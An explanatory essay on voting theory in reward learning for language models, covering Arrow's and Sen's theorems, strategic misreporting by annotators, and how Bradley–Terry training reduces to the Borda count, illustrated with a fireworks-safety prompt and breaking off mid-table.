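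Even so, most social-choice theorists would give up independence first. Conitzer and colleagues call this the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow, since ranking-based rules that keep independence end up with dictators, small ruling groups or individuals who can block a result. Independence also excludes useful evidence. In the second row of the table, C gains because 81 people prefer it to a refusal, which suggests that it has wide support. This evidence is imperfect, because rankings don't record how much people like C.

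The political theorist Gerry Mackie makes a related objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right that the ranking of Bush and Gore should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also rules out considering what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. On this view, a refusal that the model could actually give should not be called irrelevant to the ranking of two other responses.

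Some weaker conditions remove the worst of the problem. One is independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-copy of an existing option not change whether any other option wins. Conitzer and colleagues consider it important for chatbots, whose responses are often similar, and point out that the Borda count badly violates it. Ranked pairs, a voting method that meets the condition, follows the majority when there is no cycle and settles a three-way cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority. The fireworks example has no cycle, so ranked pairs chooses F however many copies the dataset contains.

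### Using strengths of preference

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. If annotators also rate how strongly they favour each response, a rule can choose the response with the highest average rating. Adding a third response then leaves the averages of the first two unchanged, provided that annotators don't rescale their ratings when they see it. Averaging also satisfies unanimity and gives no annotator special power.

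Arrow rejected this route because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen showed that the impossibility returns even with ratings if each person's scale has its own unknown zero and unit, because nobody can then say whether Chloe's 0.3 is more or less than Ana's. Adding ratings therefore requires some way to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

The comparison can be quite rough, though. In the example, if the choice moves from F to C, group A loses a total of 51 × 0.1 = 5.1 points and the other two groups gain 30 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.1 = 28.9. C therefore stays ahead of F unless one of group A's points is worth more than 5.7 of anyone else's. C also stays ahead of the refusal unless group D's points count for about 2.8 times as much as the others'. A developer who doubts that all annotators use the scale alike could report these ratios along with the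 winner. With a ratio of 5.7, the result can hold even if the ratings are fairly careless, but with a ratio of 1.1, the choice would depend on an assumption nobody can check.

Members of Group D might object that a scale from 0 to 1 understates a risk of serious injury. If they are right, the ratio of 2.8 isn't very reassuring.

### Giving up a full ranking

One reason to want a transitive ranking is that it makes the result independent of the order of comparison. In the three annotators' cycle, F beats C, C beats R, and R beats F, so in a knockout the response that skips the first round always wins. If F first meets C, for example, F wins and then loses to R. Whoever sets the schedule therefore chooses the response, and in a training pipeline the schedule may be an unintended result of how the code was written.

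A cautious way to relax transitivity is to require it for strict preferences but not for ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows has an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they agree and can each block a strict preference they oppose. Suppose the oligarchy consists of all 100 annotators. Each possible strict preference among F, C and R has at least one opponent, so all three tie, which gives the reward model no information about how to rank them.

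Another option is to return a set of acceptable responses. The rule must then also give up the requirement that its choices from different lists fit a single ranking because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that choose one winner or a set. For example, a rule could return the smallest set of responses that each beat everything outside the set by a majority. For the three annotators in the cycle, it returns F, C and R. If only F and C are on the list, it returns F alone, so C is allowed only when a refusal is available too. Veto rules also return sets, but they exclude responses on different grounds.

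A policy can also randomise. Liu and colleagues study Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind that trains each of two language models to produce responses that more annotators prefer to the other's. They prove that the best policy gives more than one response exactly when no response beats all the others by a majority. In the cycle, this policy gives F, C and R a third of the time each. *Jackpot!* recommends maximal lotteries, which choose probabilities on the same principle.

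Dividing probability equally treats the three annotators alike, but it limits harm poorly, because a user who asks five times has an 87% chance of receiving the full answer at least once. In the example with 100 annotators, F beats both alternatives, so the same method always chooses F, and the 49 annotators who oppose it gain nothing from randomisation.

### Restricting the preferences

An unrestricted domain seems prudent for safety because developers don't know in advance what annotators will think about a new kind of misuse. But if some combinations of rankings never occur, a rule doesn't have to handle them, and majority voting may then satisfy all the other conditions.

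The best-known restriction is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on one common scale, each person has a favourite point on it, and each person likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. The fireworks responses have a natural scale of caution, running from F through C to R:

- Group A likes F best, then C, then R.
- Group B likes C best, and both neighbours less.
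- Group D likes R best, then C, then F.

All 100 people therefore have single-peaked preferences, but the annotators in the cycle do not. On a single-peaked scale nobody ranks the middle option last, and in the cycle each response is somebody's last choice, so none can be the middle one. Morreau's *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* (2025) makes the same point about Condorcet's original example.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a transitive ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. With an even number of voters, ties can break transitivity, but there are no ties here. When the 100 annotators are ordered by their favourite response, from least to most cautious, the first 51 favour F, including the 50th and 51st, who are the two in the middle. Majority voting ranks F above C above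 R, with no cycle and no violation of independence.

The consistent answer is still unacceptable to 49 of the 100 people, while 81 accept C. The median voter in the example is at one end of the scale, although Black's theorem is often taken to favour compromise because the median voter tends to hold a moderate view. Arrow's conditions allow this result, since none of them concerns acceptability or the size of anyone's loss.

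One adjustment is to add phantom voters, which are fixed, fictional ballots that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. They also solve the problem of ties. Suppose the developer adds three phantom annotators who rank C first, R second and F third. C now beats F by 52 to 51 and beats R by 84 to 19. The rule still satisfies unanimity, because three phantoms can't outvote 100 real people who agree, and it keeps independence, because the phantom ballots never change. The phantoms add a small, declared bias towards caution. However, the developer chooses how many to add, and that number decides the outcome of a close vote.

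The larger difficulty is that real responses differ in length, tone and the reasons they give as well as in caution, and once opinions range over several such dimensions, majority voting usually has no stable winner. Even on one topic, the third annotator in the cycle was not unreasonable to rank the half-answer last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that discussion brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked. Annotators normally work alone, so adding discussion would change how companies collect their data.

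### Does the theorem rule out universal alignment?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems in a way that respects democratic norms. He also concludes from Sen's theorem about rights that no system trained on everyone's feedback can respect every user's private ethical preferences, so "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems aligned with particular groups.

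The first conclusion is true, but Arrow's theorem is hardly needed to show it. In the fireworks example, three reasonable rules already gave three different winners. In Mishra's own illustration, 30% of people rank three outputs 1-2-3, 45% rank them 2-3-1 and 25% rank them 3-1-2. Output 2 has the most first places, but output 1 wins a runoff between the top two by 55% to 45%. (His text swaps these results.) He doesn't mention that the rankings form a majority cycle, in which 55% prefer output 1 to output 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3 and 70% prefer 3 to 1. The example shows that rules diverge in a particularly hard case, but it doesn't show how often real annotators produce one.

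Mishra needs all of Arrow's conditions to get from disagreement between rules to an impossibility, and independence is the one most open to doubt. If a developer lets comparisons with R affect the order of F and C, many rules remain available. The theorem also doesn't apply to a developer who collects ratings and treats them as roughly comparable between people.

Dai and Fleisig list differences between RLHF and an election that also raise doubt about whether Arrow's framework fits RLHF at all. These differences are a good reason to restate the axioms, but they don't make the problem easier. If no rule meets the conditions when everyone has ranked three responses, no rule will meet them with less information about more responses.

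The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that each rule breaks some condition for some possible set of rankings, but not how often this happens. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that universal guarantees can exclude rules that work well on realistic data. They also warn that rules learnt from data can fail badly when circumstances change, so good average performance isn't enough either.

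Mishra's second conclusion, that any AI trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, doesn't follow from Sen's theorem. Sen proved only that every rule violates either unanimity or somebody's rights for some possible combination of preferences. Mishra's argument also assumes that everyone must share one output. A chat assistant can give different people different answers about poetry or politics, and Mishra's own proposal of narrower systems would do roughly the same.

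The assumption of a shared output is more realistic for safety. Members of group D worry about bystanders, and a refusal in their own conversations doesn't protect anyone from a device that someone in group A builds. Separate systems would give each group the answer it wants without settling the dispute over the figures. Conitzer and colleagues, who also consider building several AI systems, add that such systems might conflict with each other and divide people unnecessarily.

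In their position paper, they draw almost the opposite lesson from Arrow. They argue that because every rule has drawbacks, developers should choose one deliberately, using seventy years of research on those drawbacks. In one of their designs, a jury ranks each set of responses, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative population would rate a response, and a stated formula combines the predictions. They expect wider input to make systems fairer, catch factual errors and increase public acceptance.

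The paper proposes these approaches but doesn't test them. A jury multiplies the cost of each label, and predicted ratings depend on the accuracy of the model, which could be poor for small groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes some of the links between social choice and explicit aggregation methods as preprint-level work rather than settled practice.

Mishra's position on disclosure is close to that of Conitzer and colleagues. Mishra wants the voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a released model, and notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 did not include one. With a jury of all 100 annotators ranking F, C and R, the reward model would learn to put C first under the Borda count and F first under ranked pairs. Publishing the rule would at least let outsiders see which one the developer had chosen and ask why.

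## Protected rights, yes-or-no verdicts and strategic answers

Giving up independence lets a developer escape Arrow's theorem but not Sen's theorem about rights, the one Mishra relied on, because Sen never assumed independence. Sen's impossibility also holds even if the rule only has to find a best option in every list, rather than produce a full ranking.

### When rights clash with unanimity

Sen's original paper, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), shows that no rule can meet three conditions together. The rule must work for every combination of preferences, it must respect unanimity, and it must give each of at least two people a pair of options between which their own preference decides. Sen had private matters in mind for the third condition, such as the colour of a person's own walls.

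His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that Britain once banned as obscene. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to have to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

The prude has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he chooses that nobody read it. The neighbour has the same right over his own reading, and he chooses to read it. These two choices rank the neighbour reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above the prude reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the neighbour reading. Every option therefore ranks below another one, so the rule has no best option to return.

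The same thing can happen if a developer lets groups block content about themselves. Suppose two religious communities can each decide whether a model writes satire about their own faith. Each would rather its own faith be spared, but cares more that people can mock the other's.

| Satire the model will write | Community 1's ranking | Community 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| About both faiths | 2nd | 2nd |
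| About faith 1 only | 4th | 1st |
| About faith 2 only | 1st | 4th |
| About neither | 3rd | 3rd |

Each community does better by blocking satire of its own faith, whatever the other community does. Both therefore use their right to block, and the model writes no religious satire, even though both communities prefer satire of both faiths to satire of neither.

The clash arises only when people have preferences about other people's protected matters. If each community cared only about its own faith, blocking both would be best for everyone. Sen similarly suggested that liberty may depend less on the voting rule than on people respecting each other's choices. One way to avoid the clash is to ignore preferences about other people's protected matters when applying unanimity, but this is hard with comparison labels, which don't record why an annotator preferred a response.

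A second way out is to let people trade their rights. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a person should lose a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome that person likes no better. Under his proposal, the prude reads the book and the model writes satire of both faiths. Such bargains are hard to enforce in private life, because the prude could stop reading after a page. A developer controls the model, so the developer could offer the two communities a deal that lifts both blocks at once.

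The simplest approach is to apply the blocks first and let people vote only on what remains. Robert Nozick defended this view of rights in 1974, and it resembles a written content policy that overrides annotators' preferences. It gives up unanimity only where people want to interfere with each other's protected matters, which seems a reasonable sacrifice for protection against demeaning content. Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that most disagreement about offensive posts is within groups, so a group's right to block needs its own aggregation rule, which will overrule some members.

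### Voting on reasons or on verdicts

A group that decides whether to block content must reach a yes-or-no verdict, and its members usually have reasons for theirs. Suppose three reviewers accept the rule that the model should block a response if and only if harm is likely and would be severe.

| | Harm is likely | Harm would be severe | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
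| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and Christian List and Philip Pettit turned it into a general theorem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002).

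They asked for a rule that turns any consistent individual judgements into complete and consistent collective ones. The rule must be anonymous, so that only the numbers on each side matter, and systematic, so that it treats every statement the same way. The table shows that no such rule exists for three reviewers. Exactly two of them accept each of the statements "harm is likely", "harm would be severe" and "don't block". The rule must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is inconsistent, and so is rejecting them all, because that means blocking a response whose harm is neither likely nor severe.

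This is closely related to the majority cycles behind Arrow's theorem. Lederer (2026) points out in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that combining rankings is a special case of combining judgements. For example, a majority can accept each of the statements "F is safer than C", "C is safer than R" and "R is safer than F", although they can't all be true.

Most solutions give up systematicity by deciding some statements first and deriving the rest. A developer writing a safety specification can let reviewers vote on the premises and apply the rule to the results, or have them vote directly on "block" and ignore their reasons. Support for each premise can be much higher than support for "block". If 60% of a large panel accept each of two premises, and their opinions on the two are unrelated, only 36% accept both. With five such premises, about 87% of the panel must accept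 each one before a majority accepts all five.

When the premises are factual, voting on them catches more dangerous requests than voting on the conclusion. Suppose that harm is both likely and severe, and that each of three reviewers judges each point correctly with probability 0.7, independently. A majority is right about each point 78% of the time and about both 61% of the time, so voting on the premises blocks the response in 61% of cases. A single reviewer is right about both points only 49% of the time, so voting on the conclusion blocks it in 48.5% of cases. Adding reviewers widens the gap. With 101 of them, voting on the premises almost always blocks the response, while voting on the conclusion blocks it only about 42% of the time. In small panels, however, voting on the premises also produces more false alarms. If only one of the two premises is true, three reviewers wrongly block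 17% of the time when they vote on the premises, compared with 11% when they vote on the conclusion.

Voting on premises is sometimes the less cautious method. Suppose that three raters in DICES, where a single "yes" makes the verdict "unsafe", each say "yes" to a different question. All three consider the conversation unsafe, but a majority answers "no" to each question, so voting on the premises gives the verdict "safe". This violates unanimity on the verdict, which is what the developer wants to know.

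The same problem arises with the numerical estimates of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the invented annotators who judged the chance and badness of an injury. Their median estimates are 1 in 10,000 for the chance and 2,000 for the badness. The product is 0.2, so the model should give the figures, but Ben and Chloe would both withhold them. Asking separate questions about facts and values can therefore reverse the majority's verdict. That seems right here if Ben is wrong about the odds. But if Ben and Chloe disagreed with Ana only about values, her verdict would prevail over the majority's.

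Premises have a large practical advantage over a list of verdicts because they carry over better to new cases, and a specification has to cover prompts that nobody has reviewed. However, the reviewers must also agree on the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion. Chloe would reject the rule "block if and only if both premises hold" because she thinks that a severe enough harm justifies blocking even when it is unlikely.

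Another option is to accept a statement, or its denial, only if more than two-thirds of the panel support it. This prevents the contradiction when there are two premises, because if more than two-thirds accept each premise, more than one-third must accept both, which leaves fewer than two-thirds to reject the conclusion. But in the reviewers' table no statement has more than two-thirds support, so the panel decides nothing and the developer needs a default. A cautious answer like C would be the obvious choice, but it would then be the result whenever people are badly divided.

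Voting on premises also gives people a reason to lie. Reviewer 2 thinks harm is likely but doesn't want to block the response. If he says harm is unlikely, that premise loses by two votes to one and the response gets through. Lederer reports that Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007 that, on a strong definition of manipulation, a rule is safe from it only if extra support never counts against a statement and the rule decides each statement separately, which is what produced the dilemma.

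### How a false ranking can win

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently showed that if a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if one person always dictates the winner. Gibbard's version covers ballots of any form, so switching from rankings to ratings doesn't avoid the problem.

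The Borda count shows how this works in the three-response example. Give each response 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

| | F | C | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 102 | 130 | 68 | C |
| 30 members of group A falsely rank C last | 102 | 100 | 98 | F |
| All 51 members of group A falsely rank C last | 102 | 79 | 119 | R |

Thirty members of group A move the refusal above the cautious answer, which takes 30 points from C and makes their favourite win, even though nobody has changed the reported order of F and C. The trick works because Borda violates independence.

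The last row shows that the plan can easily fail. It works only if between 29 and 33 members lie. If 34 lie, the refusal (R) ties with F, and if more do, it wins. Each member of group A gains 0.1 if F replaces C and loses 0.7 if R does, so the lie is attractive only to people who know the other votes well and can coordinate. Group D can also defeat the plan if three of its members falsely rank C first, because C then beats F by 103 to 102.

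The theorem concerns a single annotator who submits a false ranking. When everyone ranks honestly, C leads by 28 points, so no single annotator can change the result. But if 28 members of group A sincerely ranked C last, F and C would tie at 102, and one more member could break the tie with a false ranking.

Averages of ratings are easy to manipulate too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 while two others give it a 6. If all three report honestly, the average is 5. By reporting 0, the first evaluator lowers it to 4, which is closer to the desired 3. The median is 6 whether that evaluator reports 3 or 0, so lying gains nothing. This holds for a single rating when each evaluator wants the result as close as possible to their own view. When several responses compete for the highest median, the theorem applies again.

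Some rules are harder to manipulate in practice than others. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) cites an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting methods. When the networks had limited information about the other voters, Borda was comparatively easy for them to manipulate, and instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, was comparatively hard. This is a reason to avoid Borda, but it doesn't guarantee that other rules are safe from manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on voters' ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

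### The cost of strategy-proof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) brought the theorem into preference learning. In their model, each annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and each annotator wants the final policy to do well by their own score. The developer wants the highest average score across annotators.

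A small example from the paper has two features, which could be read as usefulness and caution. The first annotator cares only about usefulness and the second only about caution. Response a has ½ of each, and response b has ¾ usefulness and no caution. If both annotators are honest, a wins with a total of 1, against ¾ for b. If the first annotator instead pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes usefulness, the two reported weights on caution cancel, so only usefulness counts and b wins. She gains ¼, and the other annotator loses ½. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one annotator who misreports in this way on a feature that nobody cares about can destroy almost all the value of the policy.

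Preventing such lies can also lead to poor results in the worst case. With k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average, or 1% for a pool of 100, however much data the developer collects. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator, whose favourite may be worthless to everyone else, or always choose between the same two responses, which may both be bad.

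That bound describes an extreme case. In the three-response example, following one fixed member of group A would give 69% of the best average value, and following a member of group D would give 61%. These losses of 31% and 39% are significant, but far smaller than 99%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a remedy. They fit scores for each annotator separately, take the median weight for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. An annotator can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels per annotator. The policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and labels both increase. However, one error term grows in proportion to the number of annotators, so a pool ten times larger may need a hundred times as many labels from each person to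 keep that term constant. The method also assumes that policies can combine any level of one feature with any level of another, which is often untrue in safety disputes. For example, the ignition figures make an answer more useful to both a hobbyist and an attacker, and no policy can provide them to help the hobbyist without also helping the attacker.

A reward model ranks all the responses, and rules that produce rankings can also be vulnerable to strategic answers. Lederer studied such rules, assuming that annotators want the collective ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. For three responses, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, is strategyproof. For five or more responses and an even number of annotators, no rule that treats annotators equally and respects unanimity is strategyproof. The same holds for four responses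 when the number of annotators is a multiple of four. Lederer found the proof by computer and checked it with a second program.

Lederer also measured how much an annotator can gain by lying. He compared the number of pairs on which the result agrees with her true ranking when she lies and when she is honest. With nine responses, the most that an InstructGPT annotator had to rank, a lie can multiply this number by at least 27 in the worst case under the Kemeny rule. Under Borda, the factor has no upper limit. Minimal Compromise, the best rule in his analysis, limits it to 7. This rule orders responses by the worst position that anyone gives them, so it puts C first in the three-response example. But a single annotator can push any response to the bottom by ranking it last, and in a large pool somebody will probably have done that to almost every response.

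*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies random dictatorship, which draws one annotator at random and follows that person's preference. Annotators gain nothing by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then an honest report gets them what they want. A single model can reproduce the same average results by varying its answers, so the developer doesn't have to train one model per person.

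In theory the loss has no limit, and it is greatest when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this extreme pattern in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In these, the lottery lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare. Still, some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot responses were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. In the three-response example, the lottery gives F 51% of the time, C 30% and R 19%, for an average value of about 0.60, or 77% of the best. Users can get around this lottery too by repeating a request, since five draws have a 97% chance of producing the full answer at least once.

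The same paper shows that ordinary pooled training rewards exaggeration. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers cautious answers and would honestly choose them in 70% of close comparisons. She can pull the model further toward caution by choosing them every time. An annotator who would honestly choose the same side every time cannot exaggerate, and if all annotators are like that, pooled training is strategyproof. This result covers choices between two responses, with the same mix of prompts in training and in use. A chatbot chooses among many possible responses, and in that setting lies like group A's become useful.

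Economists also use payments to encourage honest reports. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each person for the loss that their report causes to everyone else, so anyone who changes the result by lying pays more than they gain. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies it for allocating resources when people give comparisons instead of exact values. However, the mechanism is vulnerable to groups who lie together. If all 51 members of group A rated C at 0, F would win by too large a margin for any single member's rating to have changed the result, so nobody would pay anything. Charging annotators is also awkward when the developer is paying them to work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to reward honest answers even when nobody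 can check them.

Giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable does not reliably prevent strategic answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that methods which learn such weights largely assume honest reports. A patient manipulator could answer honestly on easy prompts to gain a high weight, then answer dishonestly on the prompts that matter.

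Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how often annotators lie. A crowdworker who judges a few hundred responses for pay has little reason to answer strategically and rarely knows how others will vote. The risk is greater when a company invites public feedback, because an organised group can then submit thousands of coordinated judgements. In such cases, a developer might replace strategy-proofness with the weaker requirement that a group's gain from lying stay within a limit set by its share of the population.

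## The voting rule inside standard reward learning

Near-copies of a response can distort the Borda count, and annotators can manipulate it. Both weaknesses matter for AI training because Bradley–Terry training, the standard way to turn comparisons into a reward model, ranks responses by Borda score. Developers who train this way are therefore using the Borda count, at least approximately, even if they have never thought about voting rules.

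### From the training loss to the Borda score

The proof idealises training by assuming that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give each response whatever score fits best. With unlimited comparisons, the data show exactly what share of annotators prefer any one response to another. Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to one prompt equally often, and let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z.

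1. Training searches for the scores r that minimise the loss

   L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z)).

   The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the Bradley–Terry formula.

2. Differentiate with respect to the score of one response, y. Each other response z appears in two terms, one for the annotators who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. Because P(z, y) = 1 − P(y, z), the two derivatives add up to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted win rate of y against z minus the actual one.

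3. At the minimum these differences sum to zero, so for every response y

   Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

   with both sums over the other responses z. The right-hand side, divided by the number of other responses, is the Borda score of y.

4. Add ½ to both sides, as if y also met itself and won half the time. The left-hand side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses, y included. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

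Developers often add a penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite. The penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side. That side still increases with the score, so the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

Halpern and colleagues trace the condition in step 3 back to Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for ranking tournament players in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford in 1957. These early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in 2009 in roughly the form given here, without that assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF. They were interested in "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is.

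### Why the cautious answer comes first

In the three-response example, the Borda scores are 0.65 for C, 0.51 for F and 0.34 for R. Standard training therefore ranks C, the cautious answer, first, even though F beats it head to head.

Solving the condition in step 3 for these numbers puts C 0.39 points above F, and F 0.47 points above R. The fitted model gets every pair wrong:

| Comparison | Share of annotators who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
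|---|---|---|
| F against C | 51% | 40% |
| F against R | 51% | 62% |
| C against R | 81% | 70% |

The two columns match only in each option's total. For example, F's two win rates add up to 102% in both. The model predicts that 60% of annotators prefer C to F, but only 49% do. The prediction is too high because the model has to fit C's large lead over R on the same scale.

The gap between C and F is also about ten times the 0.04 that the pair would produce alone, and in the opposite direction. If the starting model assigns the three responses equal probability and β is 0.1, the final policy gives the cautious answer about 98% of the time.

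### Tolerable and polarising responses

C does well because nobody ranks it last, whereas F is the first choice of 51 people and the last choice of the other 49. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule generally tends to favour responses that are acceptable to many people over responses that divide them. They also mention the classic objection that it rewards blandness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed how strong the effect can be in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, but options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the rest. These divisive options therefore had the highest average values, between 0.8 and 1, but their Borda scores were only 0.45 to 0.55, the same as those of options that everyone valued at about 0.35 to 0.45. Standard training learned scores that closely followed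 the Borda scores.

For safety this tendency is often welcome, since a response that half the annotators consider dangerous loses ground even if the other half love it. But the rule doesn't register how dangerous they think it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings. Once group D has ranked F last, it has no way to report that it expects a serious injury rather than a small one. Their own example is a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave the grant out, at great cost to the students who need it. Giving full weight to strong feelings has its own danger, as they point out, because it favours whoever has the most extreme preferences. (How much average value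 the Borda winner can lose is a question about welfare, separate from the ranking itself.)

The choice of voting rule matters only when annotators differ in their values or make different mistakes about different responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators disagree only through random errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the Borda ranking is the same as the ranking by average value, except under some unusual distributions.

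Hidden context can also come from the labelling instructions. In Anthropic's public dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model doesn't receive that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Pooling the labels let helpfulness judgements influence the scores on prompts where the developer probably wanted harmlessness to determine them. This is only loose support for the theorem, because the two kinds of labels came from different conversations and the result also depends on how the reward model generalises.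 The paper's proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of scores.

### The mix of responses in the comparisons

The discussion so far has assumed that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. In practice, a language model generates the responses and produces some kinds more often than others. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a response's Borda score as the chance that it beats one drawn at random from those used for comparison.

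In the example, the mix decides the winner. C is 30 percentage points better than F against a refusal, since it wins 81% of those comparisons and F wins 51%. F is only one point better than C against either of the other two answers, counting a response as level with its own copies. If refusals make up a share s of the comparison responses, C comes first when

0.30 × s > 0.01 × (1 − s),

which means when s is above about 3.2%. A starting model that almost never refuses leads to a reward model that favours the full answer, and one that refuses one time in twenty leads to a reward model that favours the cautious answer. A second round of data collection with a more cautious model could therefore reverse the ranking without any annotator changing their mind. R itself can't win with any mix, because C does at least as well against every response.

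### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers sometimes ask several annotators about the same pair and train only on the majority's choice, treating the other labels as noise. The proof above still works, but P(y, z) is now 1 if most annotators prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. A response's average win rate becomes the share of majority contests it wins, so the reward model ranks responses by the number of contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for reward models.

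F now wins two contests, C one and R none, so F comes first whatever the mix of responses. Xiao and colleagues show that training on majority labels always puts a Condorcet winner first and returns the majority ranking whenever there is one. It also preserves unanimity, as does idealised training on the original labels, though reward models with a restricted form can violate it.

The minority loses all its influence on the pairs where it was outvoted. In the example, the majority labels are the same ones group A would have produced alone, so the other 49 annotators have no effect on the result. The result is also fragile, because if two members of group A come to think like group B, F drops from first place to last. Under Borda, the same change lowers F's score from 0.51 to 0.49, and F stays second.

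Majority labels also remove information that the policy could use. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses. With the original labels, if both responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the policy gives that response 60% of the time. With majority labels, the win rate in the data is 100%, so a larger score gap always fits better, and only the penalty on large scores limits the gap. If that penalty is weak, the policy almost always gives the majority's response. Xiao and colleagues consider it unfair to ignore the other 40%.

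Xiao and colleagues also use Copeland's rule to explain why RLHF works well in practice. They argue that most developers pay for only one label per pair, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1 and standard training coincides with Copeland's rule. But one person's choice is a poor guide to the majority. If a different randomly chosen annotator judges each of the three pairs, F wins both its contests only 26% of the time, C wins both of its contests 40% of the time, and the three labels form a cycle 25% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar prompts also pools their labels, which probably restores the split win rates and brings the result back towards Borda. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of single labels largely incidental.

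### How near-duplicates change the ranking

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings. Suppose a dataset for the fireworks prompt contains 60 versions of the full answer, 38 of the cautious answer and 2 refusals, and that annotators see no difference between versions. Refusals make up 2% of the responses, so F ranks above C. Adding two rewordings of the refusal raises that share to 4 out of 102, or 3.9%, and C overtakes F, although the new texts contain no information about F or C. F and C are very close in both cases, but a low β can magnify a small gap.

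Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with a larger shift. Annotators prefer a to b 64% of the time, b to c 64% and c to a 55%. The table adds up each response's win rates, including one half against itself:

| | a | b | c | Copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three responses | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 | |
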